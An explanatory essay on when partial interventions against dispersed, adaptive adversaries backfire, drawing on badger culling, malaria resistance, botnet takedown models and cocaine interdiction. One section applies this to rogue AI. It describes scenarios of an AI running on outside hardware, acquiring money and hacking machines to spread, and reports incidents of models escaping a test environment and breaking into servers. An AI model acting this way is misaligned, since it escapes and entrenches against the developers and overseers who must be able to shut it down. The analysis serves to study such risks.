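# Why partial interventions against an entrenched adaptive adversary can backfire

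## What it means for an intervention to backfire

An intervention against an opponent backfires when it leaves the opponent stronger, or the harm greater, than if nobody had acted. The risk arises mainly with dispersed opponents, because police forces, armies, finance ministries and computer-security teams can rarely reach everything such an opponent owns. They arrest some of its leaders, close some of its routes or seize some of its machines, and whatever survives can rebuild, move or change its methods. Often the opponent still ends up worse off, but sometimes the action makes the problem worse, after money has been spent and perhaps lives lost.

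British policy in Northern Ireland is an example. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) estimates how six major British measures from 1969 to 1992 each changed the risk of new attacks. By the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's count, the risk rose with three measures, fell with one and did not seem to change with the other two. The one that reduced the risk was Operation Motorman, a surge of more than 30,000 troops. This single success is weak evidence that enough force works, since the six measures differed in kind as well as in size.

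### Terms

A partial intervention is an action that reaches only some of an adversary's assets, routes, leaders or hosts (the companies and computers on which an online operation runs). Coverage is the share of the adversary's assets that the action reaches. If a criminal group runs 100 servers and the police seize 60, coverage is 60%. The police can count the servers they seize but have to estimate the total, so a raid that takes every server on their list may still be partial without their knowing it. Coverage can also differ by kind of asset, as when a raid takes 60% of the servers and none of the money.

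An adaptive adversary changes its methods in response to actions against it. An entrenched adversary holds assets in many places, with enough redundancy (spare or duplicate parts) to survive the loss of any one. An opponent can have either property without the other. A burglar who moves to the next street when patrols begin is adaptive but hardly entrenched, while bindweed, which regrows from fragments of root left in the soil, is entrenched but doesn't adapt to what the gardener does. Partial action is risky against an opponent with both properties, because redundancy lets it survive the first intervention and adaptation lets it use the time afterward to change its methods.

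### Four outcomes

A partial intervention can have roughly four outcomes. It can do lasting damage, leaving the adversary weaker than it would otherwise have been for as long as anyone keeps measuring. It can lead to recovery, in which the adversary returns towards its earlier level after a temporary loss. It can cause displacement, in which the activity moves to another place, method or operator. Or it can backfire, leaving the adversary stronger, or the harm greater, than if no one had intervened.

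People often report an adversary's recovery as backfire, but recovery is a much weaker result. Suppose a fraud ring loses half its income for six months and then regains all of it. Its victims have kept the equivalent of three months of the ring's usual income, which they would otherwise have lost. The operation may not have been worth its cost, but it did not make the ring stronger. It would have backfired if the ring's income had risen above what it would have been without the operation.

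Displacement fits poorly with the other outcomes because the word describes where the activity went, not how much of it remains. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms, in which offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of offence. It treats the replacement of arrested offenders by new ones separately, because displacement in the strict sense involves the same offenders. For actions against a whole market or network, it is more practical to count replacement as displacement too. When a drug route reopens under new management, for example, the activity has moved to another operator, and buyers may not notice the change.

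An intervention can displace some crime and still do good. In the Center's worked example, a project leads to 100 fewer crimes in its target area and 50 more in a comparison area, a net reduction of 50. The Center calls this "benign" displacement, and also applies the term to a shift from robbery to petty theft or the move of a street drug market from a residential district to a remote one. "Malign" displacement makes matters worse, for instance by concentrating crime on fewer or more vulnerable victims. If an action prevents G crimes and pushes D crimes elsewhere, and each displaced crime does s times the harm of a prevented one, the action backfires when s × D is greater than G. With 100 crimes prevented and 50 displaced, that happens when each displaced crime does more than twice the harm of a prevented one.

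A project can also have the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places or categories it never targeted. For example, a campaign against commercial burglary may also reduce shoplifting. The reviews summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing give little support to the common belief that crime simply moves elsewhere. Of the 33 studies in Eck's 1993 review, 91% found either no displacement or displacement smaller than the reduction in crime. Hesseling's 1994 review covered 55 studies, and 40% of them reported no displacement. In another 13 studies, where researchers could compare displacement and diffusion with the direct effect, any displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

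Backfire therefore looks like the exception in ordinary crime prevention, and anyone who alleges it in a particular case needs evidence. The reviews are weaker evidence about entrenched organisations, which, unlike a shoplifter who finds one store better guarded, may have reserves in other countries to draw on.

### The need for a baseline

An intervention backfires when it makes an outcome worse than it would have been without the intervention. Suppose the outcome is measured so that higher numbers are worse. If Y₁ is its value at some time after the intervention, and Y₀ is the value it would have had at that same time without the intervention, then the effect of the intervention is Y₁ − Y₀. The intervention has backfired on that measure if this difference is greater than zero.

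Nobody observes Y₀. An agency knows the value from before it acted, but comparing against it can mislead in either direction. Opponents attract attention while they are growing, so one may well be larger a year after a successful raid than it was the day before. Agencies also tend to act at peaks, such as after the worst month of violence, when the following months would probably have been calmer even without intervention.

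A controlled experiment gets around this difficulty by leaving some places alone. A randomised trial of raids on cartels is unlikely, but Britain ran such an experiment on badgers, which carry bovine tuberculosis (TB) and can pass it to cattle. The experiment shows how a baseline works, but because badgers do not plan, it has no bearing on how a thinking opponent behaves. *Exploration of the power of routine surveillance data* describes the design of this Randomised Badger Culling Trial. Researchers grouped 30 areas of 100 square kilometres each into ten matched sets of three. Within each set, they randomly assigned one area to widespread annual culling, one to localised culling near infected herds and one to no culling. The areas without culling stood in for Y₀.

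Localised badger culling turned out worse than doing nothing. According to the first part of *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses*, an interim analysis in 2003 showed a raised risk of confirmed TB in cattle herds and led to the suspension of that part of the trial. Later field studies estimated that culling had made badgers range more widely and mix more, which spread the infection. Without the unculled areas for comparison, an observer would have seen plenty of TB in the culled areas but could not have told whether the cull had caused it or merely failed to stop it.

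*‘Big science’ in the field*, a history of the trial, reports that widespread culling was associated with 19% lower TB incidence inside the culling zones and 29% higher incidence in the land around them. If, without culling, a zone would have had A infected herds and the surrounding land B, the cull prevents 0.19 × A infections and adds 0.29 × B, so it does net harm when B is more than about two-thirds of A. A small zone has more border relative to its area than a large one, so the same method could do net harm on a small scale and net good on a large one.

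Statisticians still argue about these figures. *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* disputes the benefit inside the zones. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in the second part of the re-evaluation, applied a range of statistical models to the neighbouring land and found consistently high probabilities that culling had done harm there during the trial. If both papers are right, the widespread cull had no benefit inside its zones and did harm outside them. So much remains in dispute even after a randomised trial with an unculled comparison group that police and military cases, where the baseline is usually an estimate, call for caution.

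### The choice of yardstick

Even a perfect baseline does not settle whether an intervention backfired, because an adversary can reasonably be measured in several ways, and those measures can move in different directions. They include its size, income and dispersion, the violence it commits, and the resources needed for the next action against it.

In an invented example, a criminal group runs 100 servers, spread evenly over five hosting companies. The police persuade three of the companies to cooperate and seize the 60 servers they host. The table compares the group's position a year later with the position it would have reached if the police had not acted, which no investigator could observe in a real case.

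| Yardstick | Before the seizure | A year later without the seizure | A year later with the seizure | Effect of the seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 100 | 150 | 120 | Success |
| Monthly income | $1.0 million | $1.5 million | $0.9 million | Success |
| Violent threats to victims per month | 10 | 15 | 15 | None |
| Hosting companies in use | 5 | 6 | 20 | Backfire |
| Companies needed for a seizure of 60% of servers | 3 | 4 | 12 | Backfire |

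Comparing the 120 servers with the original 100 shows that the group grew, but not that the raid backfired, since the group would have had 150 servers if left alone. The date of the measurement matters too. A week after the raid the count might have been 40, which would have made the raid look much more successful. If the group then grew steadily from 40 to 120, it averaged about 80 servers over the year, compared with 125 if there had been no raid, so the raid did suppress the activity for a good while.

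The last two rows show the raid's drawback. The group now keeps six servers at each of 20 companies, and a second raid with the same coverage would need 12 companies to act together, up from three. If the police never expect to return, the lost income is probably the measure that matters, and the raid was worth doing. But if they intended it as the start of a campaign, or if the group might later do something far worse than fraud, the police may have used their easiest opportunity for a modest gain. Statistical methods can't settle which of these judgements is right, and many disputes over whether an operation "worked" are about which measure to use.

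### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers have begun to plan for an AI system that its developers can no longer switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as at least one general-purpose AI system operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", and includes cases where people passively hand control over. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the safety report's wording and treats its two cases differently. If regaining control is extremely costly, responders need a plan for the incident itself, but if it is impossible, only work done beforehand can help.

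According to the safety report, loss of control is more likely if AI systems are "misaligned", meaning that their goals conflict with the intentions of their developers, their users or society. Misalignment does not imply malice and can come from an ordinary mistake in training. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had competently learned the wrong goal. A misaligned system with enough ability and access could become a rogue AI, which is a system that operates outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users.

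Such a system would be hardest to stop if it held distributed assets, meaning computers, money and accounts spread across so many places and owners that no single company or government could switch off or freeze them all. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes how this might happen. In his scenario, an AI system arranges to run on an outside provider's hardware, where its developer cannot shut it down. It either pays for the service itself or runs without the knowledge of the people paying. It then spreads by hacking more machines or acquiring money such as Bitcoin. Gruetzemacher describes a deeply entrenched rogue AI that prepares countermeasures in advance and may control money or physical assets, as well as a swarm of much less capable agents that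 copy themselves across cloud services and consumer devices. Either would be an entrenched and adaptive adversary in the sense defined above. If a cloud company deleted the copies on its own machines, or a bank froze one account, that would be a partial intervention.

All this is hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts as sharply divided. Some call such scenarios implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. The report judged in February that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long enough to bring such scenarios about, but events since then have come closer to them. In July 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI's models got out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, responded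 that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts the year's incidents by type and concludes that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

No known AI system has held computers, money and accounts in many places while governments and companies tried to take them away. Drug traffickers, cartels, sanctions evaders and several kinds of computer criminal have done so for decades, and the evidence on partial intervention comes from them. They differ from an AI in ways that limit the comparison, including that they cannot make working copies of themselves.

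## How removing part of an adversary can leave it stronger

Removing part of an adversary can make it stronger later only if the intervention also changes something besides its size, such as the mix of assets it holds, how they connect or how fast it grows. If the survivors only multiply, the intervention just sets the adversary back. Simple models of regrowth, selection and network structure show how these other changes can strengthen it. The models treat the adversary as a population of hosts, which may represent computers, companies or people.

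### Regrowth

Suppose an adversary has N hosts and an intervention removes a share f of them, leaving N × (1 − f). If the survivors double in number every T days, the adversary is back at N after a delay of

T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) days,

where log₂ of a number is how many doublings it takes to reach that number from 1. Removing half of the hosts costs the adversary one doubling time, removing 90% costs it 3.3 and removing 99% costs it 6.6. For an adversary that doubles every ten days, those are delays of 10, 33 and 66 days.

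Removing the last few hosts delays an adversary's regrowth far more than removing the same number earlier. If it has 1,000 hosts, removing the first 900 sets it back 3.3 doubling times. Removing the next 90 sets it back another 3.3, and so does removing the next nine. An agency that measures its progress in hosts seized will be tempted to stop just as each further seizure would delay regrowth the most.

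If an adversary regrows at a steady rate, a partial strike delays it but never backfires. After a strike that removes 90% of its hosts, the adversary has a tenth of the hosts it would otherwise have had, and this ratio holds as long as growth remains exponential. If growth levels off at a ceiling, the adversary eventually catches up to where it would have been, which is recovery in the sense defined earlier. It can't overtake that level, because it follows the same growth rule from a lower starting point. The delay may also be very useful. An agency that could remove 90% of the hosts every 3.3 doubling times would keep the adversary from ever exceeding its original size.

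The result changes if the strike speeds up growth, for example because scarcity raises the price of what the adversary sells. If a strike removed 90% of the adversary and its doubling time fell permanently from ten days to eight, it would overtake the size it would have reached without the strike after about 133 days. A lasting increase in growth rate eventually outweighs any one-off cut, so someone assessing a strike needs to know how fast the survivors are growing as well as how many there are.

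### Selection

In the regrowth model, all hosts are alike, but interventions usually reach some more easily than others. Suppose that 900 of an adversary's 1,000 hosts are easy to reach and 100 are hard, and that a strike removes 95% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. That leaves 145 hosts, 45 easy and 100 hard. If both kinds then regrow in proportion until the total is 1,000 again, the adversary will have about 310 easy hosts and 690 hard ones. An identical second strike would leave about 705 hosts.

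| Strike | Easy hosts before | Hard hosts before | Hosts left | Delay, in doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 100 | 145 | 2.8 |
| Second | 310 | 690 | 705 | 0.5 |
| Third | 22 | 978 | 979 | 0.03 |

Each strike removes 95% of the easy hosts and none of the hard ones, so it multiplies the ratio of hard to easy hosts by 20. Coverage falls from 85.5% in the first round to about 2% in the third, even though the agency does the same thing each time.

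Whether this counts as backfire depends on what was limiting the number of hard hosts to 100. If nothing was, they would have multiplied without the strike. By the time the struck adversary had recovered to 1,000 hosts, an untouched one would have had the same 690 hard hosts and about 6,200 easy ones. The strike would have raised the share of hard hosts but not their number. But if something scarce, such as customers or the operators' time, limits the adversary to 1,000 hosts, the number of hard hosts would have stayed at 100 without the strike, so the strike has added 590 hosts that the agency cannot reach.

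Biologists call this second process competitive release, and they have measured it in infections. Huijben, Chan and colleagues infected mice with a mixture of drug-sensitive and drug-resistant malaria parasites (*The impact of within-host ecology on the fitness of a drug-resistant parasite*, 2018). In untreated mice, competition from the sensitive parasites cut the density of resistant ones by 75% to 99.9%, compared with infections with the resistant strain alone. Treating the mixed infections raised resistant densities 30- to 500-fold. The drug made no difference to resistant parasites growing alone, so their gain in the mixed infections came from the removal of competitors.

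An earlier experiment shows treatment backfiring on at least one measure, transmission. Huijben, Bell and colleagues (2013), in *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, gave some infected mice a drug for five or seven days, gave others a single dose and left a third group untreated. Resistant parasites were rare at the start, with about ten for every million sensitive ones in one version of the experiment and far fewer in the other, and they barely reached detectable levels in untreated mice. The estimated chance that resistant parasites would infect a mosquito was 162 times higher after the long treatment than after the lightest one. Counting both strains, mice on the long course were also more infectious than untreated mice in the weeks after treatment. The untreated mice were still the sickest, so treatment helped the mice that received it, but the long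 course also increased the risk of infection for others.

Such large effects may be uncommon outside the laboratory. In simulations from *Within-host competition can delay evolution of drug resistance in malaria*, where malaria transmission was low, resistant parasites gained almost nothing from treatment in 77% of mixed infections and gained a lot in about 9%. Where transmission was high, the figures were 97% and about 1%.

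#### Whether to leave the easy part in place

If easy hosts hold back hard ones, it may be better to leave some of them alone. Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when this would be true of an infection or a tumour. They compared removing all the sensitive cells as fast as possible with "containment", which in their usage means killing just enough of them to keep the total at the highest level the patient can tolerate. Sensitive cells crowd the resistant ones, which slows them down, but their own offspring can also turn resistant. The two effects balance when the number of resistant cells is

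R = ε × (K − P),

if resistance carries no handicap. Here ε is the share of sensitive offspring that turn resistant, K is the number of cells at which crowding would stop all replication, and P is the tolerable total. Above R, the crowding matters more and the sensitive cells are useful. Below it, they do more harm than good for the time being.

If K is 1,000, P is 500 and 1% of new easy hosts turn hard (ε), the balance point is five hard hosts. An adversary with 100 hard hosts is far above that, so leaving easy hosts in place would slow the growth in hard ones. If half of new easy hosts turned hard, the balance point would be 250. The same adversary would then be below it, and rapid removal might well be better. In the medical model, containment can more than double the time before treatment fails, but it can also make a bad prognosis worse. Hansen and colleagues regard aggressive treatment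 as the obvious choice if it reliably removes everything.

Doctors have begun to try the idea on cancer patients. According to *Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic*, a trial at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida treated men with advanced prostate cancer until a blood marker of the tumour had halved, then paused treatment until the marker returned to its starting level. The median time before the disease progressed was 33.5 months, compared with 14.3 months in a group on standard care. Wu, Strobl and Scott (2026), in *Adaptive therapy and its challenges*, are more guarded, writing that the approach maintains and "potentially" extends control of the tumour. For it to work, they write, resistant cells must already be present and impossible to eliminate, they must compete with the sensitive ones, and treatment must not push sensitive cells into a lasting drug-tolerant state.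 Doctors also need a reliable way to track the tumour.

These conditions are harder to meet with a thinking opponent. Cells become resistant by chance, but people can study what happened to their colleagues and deliberately turn easy hosts into hard ones, which raises ε and favours quick removal. Competition may also be missing. Rival drug gangs compete for the same customers, so removing one can make room for another, but the machines in a single criminal network do not necessarily compete with each other. Selection is therefore more likely to make an intervention backfire in a crowded market than inside one organisation, unless the organisation's hosts share a scarce resource.

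### Network structure

Hosts also depend on one another. A criminal network needs to pass on orders, money or goods, so cutting the connections between its members can cripple it even if most of them survive. Network scientists represent the hosts as nodes and the connections between them as links. A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with far more links than most.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, links joined nodes at random, so most nodes had a similar number. The other, a "scale-free" network, had a few hubs and many nodes with only one or two links. When they removed 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random, the average distance between the remaining nodes, counted in links, did not change, but it doubled when they removed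 the 5% with the most links. When they removed the most-connected nodes first, the scale-free network broke into fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, and the random one after about 28%. For a map of the internet's structure at the time, the figure was only 3%.

Random removal has to go much further. Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, derived the fraction of nodes that must disappear before a randomly connected network falls apart:

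p_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1), where κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

Here k is the degree of a node, ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average squared degree. The ratio κ is the average degree of a node reached by following a link, and it is higher than ⟨k⟩ because links lead disproportionately to well-connected nodes. A node reached this way has, on average, κ − 1 other links. If an intervention has removed a share p of all nodes at random, about (κ − 1) × (1 − p) of those links still lead to a remaining node. The network holds together while this number is above one, and setting it equal to one gives the formula.

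In a random network with an average degree of 4, ⟨k²⟩ is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 20/4 = 5 and the critical fraction is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. Removing half the nodes would lower the average degree to 2 and still leave about 80% of the survivors connected in a single cluster. Hubs raise the critical fraction because squaring the degrees gives them much more weight in κ. Cohen and colleagues estimated that it is above 99% for the internet.

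The share of a network's nodes removed is a poor guide to the damage done. Removing the right 18% of nodes can break up a hub-based network, while removing 70% of nodes at random from a random network leaves a connected core. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* also finds that removing the most connected nodes causes disruption well before the network collapses. But breaking up a network achieves less when its members depend little on one another, because cells that can operate without orders may carry on after losing contact.

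#### Networks that repair themselves

In these models, removal can only damage the network, because the survivors never form new links. *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* (Yen and Reiter, 2012) includes repair in its model of peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected machines pass instructions among themselves instead of taking them from a central server. Each machine keeps a list of others and exchanges entries with its neighbours, so it can replace any neighbours it loses.

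Assortativity measures how far nodes link to others of similar degree. It is zero in a random network and one when neighbours' degrees match perfectly. Yen and Reiter simulated the rules followed by a botnet called Waledac and found an average assortativity of 0.39, higher than in typical social networks. Measurements on 13 machines infected by another botnet, Storm, ranged from 0.48 to 0.84, although those machines shared a local network and may have been unusually likely to contact each other.

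Removing hubs does less damage in an assortative network, where hubs mostly connect to other hubs, because it takes out one cluster and strands fewer ordinary machines. Assortativity also helps with repair, because a machine that finds one hub can easily find more. In the simulations, each machine that lost a neighbour formed a new link to a random machine within a set number of steps. When that number was large enough, randomly removing 2% of 5,000 machines left messages with shorter paths than before the takedown. The same number of links now joined fewer machines, and many of the new links led to hubs.

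That is a mild backfire, as measured by communication efficiency. The botnet was still 2% smaller, and after a 10% removal its efficiency did not fully recover. The result applies to small, untargeted removals, such as users cleaning their own computers without coordinating.

Yen and Reiter found that removing "bridges" between clusters damaged communication more than removing hubs, and that the damage was harder to repair. Bridges are fairly well-connected machines whose neighbours have few links to each other, so once a bridge is gone, messages between its neighbours must take a detour. Investigators can count a machine's contacts by watching that machine alone, but to identify a bridge they must also see whether its contacts talk to each other. Partial information was still useful. In the simulation, splitting the network among 200 observers who each saw only their own part raised the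 share of machines still connected by only 5% in the most assortative networks.

#### What dispersal costs the adversary

An adversary that keeps losing its hubs may learn to do without them, which makes the next intervention harder. But hubs make a network more efficient. Albert and colleagues found shorter paths in a hub-based network than in a random network with the same number of nodes and links. In their 130-node example, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to more than 60% of the nodes in the hub-based network, but only 27% in the random one. An organisation that gives up its hubs must pass orders and money through more people, which takes longer and gives investigators more chances to detect them. Spare servers and duplicate suppliers also cost money.

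Forced dispersal therefore harms the adversary now but protects it later, so its value depends on what the agency plans to do next, as does the choice of measure. The agency also has to keep up the pressure, because an adversary left alone has every reason to rebuild.

None of these models covers every risk. A strike can also show the adversary what investigators know or give it a reason to strike first.

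### Evidence from crime displacement

Evidence from ordinary policing, where almost every intervention is partial, suggests that backfire is not the normal result of partial action. The early reviews described in the previous section found that displacement rarely cancelled out the gains, and later, larger reviews found the same.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder or less rewarding to commit. They found evidence of displacement in 26% of their observations and evidence that benefits had spread beyond the target in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it was smaller on average than the reduction in crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat such figures as a general guide, since the reviewers recorded only whether results were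 "consistent with" either effect.

Studies of "hot spots" policing, which concentrates officers on the few street corners and blocks where crime is heaviest, have found similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 78 tests, 62 of which reported notable reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised experiments, but nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to receive displaced crime. *Disorder policing to reduce crime*, a review of 56 studies, also found benefits in surrounding areas. Working with residents and on local problems had the strongest effects, while aggressive enforcement against minor disorder had no significant effect.

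Displacement and lasting deterrence can cancel out. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, analysed 3,423 surprise roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, each lasting five or six hours. Violent crime nearby fell by 35% on average during a roadblock and rose by 6% just after it ended. Over the next two or three days it dropped below normal again, which made up for the rise. They found no movement of crime to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. They suspect unpredictability helped, because offenders could not tell where the police would appear next.

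One exception is a large experiment in Bogotá, described by Carvalho and Guerra, in which extra patrols had a negligible direct effect on the streets that received them, while the programme as a whole pushed an estimated 872 crimes into nearby streets. Braga and colleagues mention another study in which crime went up.

This evidence counts heavily against the idea that partial action usually fails, but it is less informative about the models above. Most studies look for displaced crime only in the immediate surroundings, and Carvalho and Guerra point out that it may well move further away. Few check whether offenders changed their methods or hours, as selection would predict. Organised markets fit the models better than street crime does, and partial action has a worse record against them. Carvalho and Guerra cite a 1990 review by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman of 18 crackdowns on offences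 including prostitution, drink-driving and drug dealing. Most reduced crime at first. Displacement appeared in four, all crackdowns on drug trafficking, where suppliers and regular buyers remain after the police arrest some of the dealers.

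## Cocaine interdiction in Central America

For five decades, US forces and their partners have tried to intercept cocaine on its way from South America to the United States. This work, known as interdiction, cost the US government $4.7 billion in fiscal year 2016, about 18% of its drug-control spending. As smuggling routes spread, the area the forces have to watch grew from 2 million square miles in 1996 to 7 million in 2017.

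*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* (Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues, 2019) proposes that trafficking spreads because traffickers and interdiction forces keep responding to each other, so even competent interdiction would scatter it. Critics of interdiction instead blame the method for this spread, while supporters blame a lack of ships, money and honest local partners. Magliocca and colleagues built a simulation called NarcoLogic to test their explanation.

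### The NarcoLogic model

NarcoLogic is an agent-based model, a simulation in which decision-makers follow simple rules and researchers study the resulting pattern. It covers the six countries from Guatemala to Panama in 180 monthly steps ending in 2014. The model scatters possible trafficking sites, or nodes, over the most suitable land in each department (province), favouring remote and forested places near borders. One-way routes link the nodes to each other and eventually to Mexico.

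Three kinds of agent act on this map. Two "Network Agents", which open and close nodes, represent competing trafficking organisations based in Mexico or Colombia. At each open node, a "Node Agent" represents a local transport group that buys cocaine from the south and divides it among buyers further north. A single "Interdiction Agent" represents all police and military forces in the region.

The simulated traffickers trade profit against risk. A kilogram of cocaine costs $4,500 in Panama and gains $4.46 in value with every kilometre north. A long direct trip shares the profit among fewer groups, but the risk of seizure rises with distance. Each Node Agent estimates that risk from experience. In the baseline setting, the perceived chance of a seizure on a route is

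(I + 2)/(t + 2.5),

where t is the number of months observed and I is the number of seizures in that time. A newcomer therefore expects an 80% chance of losing a shipment. Ten quiet months bring the estimate down to 16%, while three seizures in those ten months would leave it at 40%. A higher estimate adds a risk premium to the price of moving cocaine along the route. Node Agents also give too much weight to unusually large payoffs, which can tempt them onto dangerous routes.

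The Network Agents look at losses across the whole region. Each tolerates losses up to a set share of the best profit it made on any route that month. When losses exceed that limit, it opens new nodes in proportion to the excess, up to a maximum. For example, if it can tolerate losses of $10 million and loses $30 million, it opens three new nodes. When losses are below the limit, it closes its riskiest nodes and concentrates traffic on the rest.

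The Interdiction Agent starts with no record of past traffic. At first it expects the most success on long routes and the least in remote or coastal areas, and it later prioritizes routes that have yielded large seizures. Each month it polices as many of the most promising routes as its capacity allows, 125 at the baseline, and seizes every shipment on them. It aims to seize 30% of all cocaine in transit. Its capacity grows when it exceeds this target and shrinks when it falls short, because the researchers assumed that successful seizures attract larger budgets.

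#### How well it fits the record

Magliocca and colleagues compared the simulation with the Consolidated Counterdrug Database, in which the US government records estimates of individual cocaine shipments. The simulation reproduced the broad movement of the trade. Traffickers first used direct routes to the northern countries, then turned to shorter, less profitable trips further south as seizures mounted. In simulated Panama, the first shipments arrived between 2006 and 2008 and went through only a few nodes. Later seizures there split the traffic among many shifting nodes, but the total volume kept growing until 2012. Researchers call the move to a new area the "balloon effect" and the break-up into many small routes the "cockroach effect".

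At the local level, the simulated flows correlated with the recorded ones to a statistically significant degree in five areas, including Costa Rica and the Honduran department of Gracias a Dios. The simulated volumes were also roughly the right size in seven of the eight departments examined, all except Petén in northern Guatemala. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had searched for settings that produced significant correlations and had used data from at least three of the five areas in that search.

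They also ran a version without Network Agents, in which each local group considered only its own costs. It fitted much worse, and no cocaine moved through Gracias a Dios or Darién, the remote Panamanian province next to Colombia. Only an organisation with a view of the whole region had reason to pay for such long detours.

The most direct evidence on interdiction comes from runs in which the researchers varied how many routes the forces could police. With more capacity, the forces seized more cocaine, so an agency that measured its success in tonnes would have seen progress. But raising capacity above the baseline did not significantly increase the total value of the cocaine seized, because traffickers arranged to take their losses where the drug was still cheap. The number of active nodes did not fall either, although the cocaine moved along fewer routes at any one time.

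Authorities have never seized more than 25% of the estimated cocaine flow, according to a study that Magliocca and colleagues cite. More cocaine entered the United States in 2015 than in any earlier year.

#### What the simulation can show about cause

NarcoLogic shows that interdiction could have scattered the trade in roughly the way the records suggest. It does not establish that interdiction did so, because the researchers built part of that result into the model's rules. A Network Agent opens new nodes whenever its losses exceed its tolerance, so heavy enough seizures will spread the simulated traffic. The model's good fit to the records makes this rule plausible, but a different rule might fit equally well.

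The comparison that the researchers stress most, between simulations with and without Network Agents, is evidence about how traffickers organise themselves. It does not isolate the effect of interdiction, and Central America has no equivalent of the badger trial's unculled areas. The simulation also takes the total supply of cocaine from the same database, and this supply rises over time whatever the interdiction forces do, so simulated seizures cannot discourage coca growing. In reality, a growing trade might have spread to new places even without pressure from the police.

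The records are biased because agencies find shipments where they look for them, so a shift in patrols can resemble a shift in traffic. Magliocca and colleagues acknowledge that such data are unreliable and incomplete. They still conclude that interdiction made trafficking as widespread as it is, and that more interdiction will spread it further. The first claim is a reasonable reading of the history, but the second goes beyond their own test, in which extra interdiction capacity failed to reduce the number of active nodes but did not clearly increase it.

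### The price effect

*NarcoLogic 1.0.0*, an entry in CoMSES Net's library of computer models, claims that current efforts leave trafficking networks "more widespread, resilient, and economically powerful". Whether interdiction enriches traffickers depends on how buyers respond to higher prices.

Economists measure this response as the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought for each 1% change in price. Estimates for illegal drugs vary, but suppose the elasticity for cocaine is a constant −0.5. If interdiction raises the retail price by 20%, the quantity sold falls by about 9%, to 1.2^(−0.5), or 0.913, of its old level. Revenue is price times quantity, so it rises by nearly 10%, to 1.2 × 0.913, or 1.095, times its old level. A price increase raises revenue whenever the elasticity is between 0 and −1. If the elasticity were −1.5, the same price increase would cut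 revenue by about 9%.

Street dealers receive the extra money first and pass some of it up the chain to wholesalers and smugglers. But prices rose because supplying the drug became more expensive, and the new costs may absorb all of the gain. Suppose traffickers sell 100 units at $100 each, at a cost of $80 each. Interdiction then adds $20 to both the cost and the price, and sales fall to about 91.3 units. Revenue rises from $10,000 to about $10,950, but costs rise from $8,000 to about $9,130, so profit falls from $2,000 to about $1,830.

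A trafficker whose route the police never touch does much better, because their costs stay at $80 while the market price rises to $120, which doubles the profit on each unit. Interdiction can therefore weaken the trade as a whole while enriching the groups that are best at avoiding it, much as the drug treatment in the mouse experiments favoured resistant parasites. The smugglers' added costs also become income for pilots, boat crews and corrupt officials, and those officials can make the next operation harder.

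Seizures far from the final market may barely change the retail price. At the prices in NarcoLogic, traffickers who lose a quarter of their shipments soon after Panama have to buy 1.33 kilograms there for each kilogram they deliver, which adds $1,500 to its cost. Carrying that kilogram 1,000 kilometres north adds $4,460 to its value. Jonathan Caulkins, a drug-policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Inter-American Dialogue (2026) that seizing a large shipment does traffickers little harm, because "they can usually just replace it". In a Small Wars Journal article (2026), Caulkins writes that destroying a network's capacity to move drugs is more valuable than seizing the drugs.

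Supporters of interdiction can fairly reply that enforcement in source and transit countries keeps cocaine more expensive than it would be in a legal market. The higher price presumably discourages some use, so interdiction as a whole may do some good even if increasing it further would achieve little.

### Supply shocks that reduced use or deaths

Drug markets have sometimes lost more supply than users could easily replace. Australia had a severe heroin shortage in early 2001. Prices rose sharply, purity fell, and opioid overdose deaths among people aged 15 to 54 dropped from 938 in 2000 to 386 in 2001, then stayed near that level for several years. Some users turned to cocaine or methamphetamine, but not enough to offset the fall in deaths. The Australian police credited their arrests of major importers. Other explanations include poor opium harvests in Myanmar and a decision by Asian traffickers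 to switch to methamphetamine, and researchers have not settled how much each contributed.

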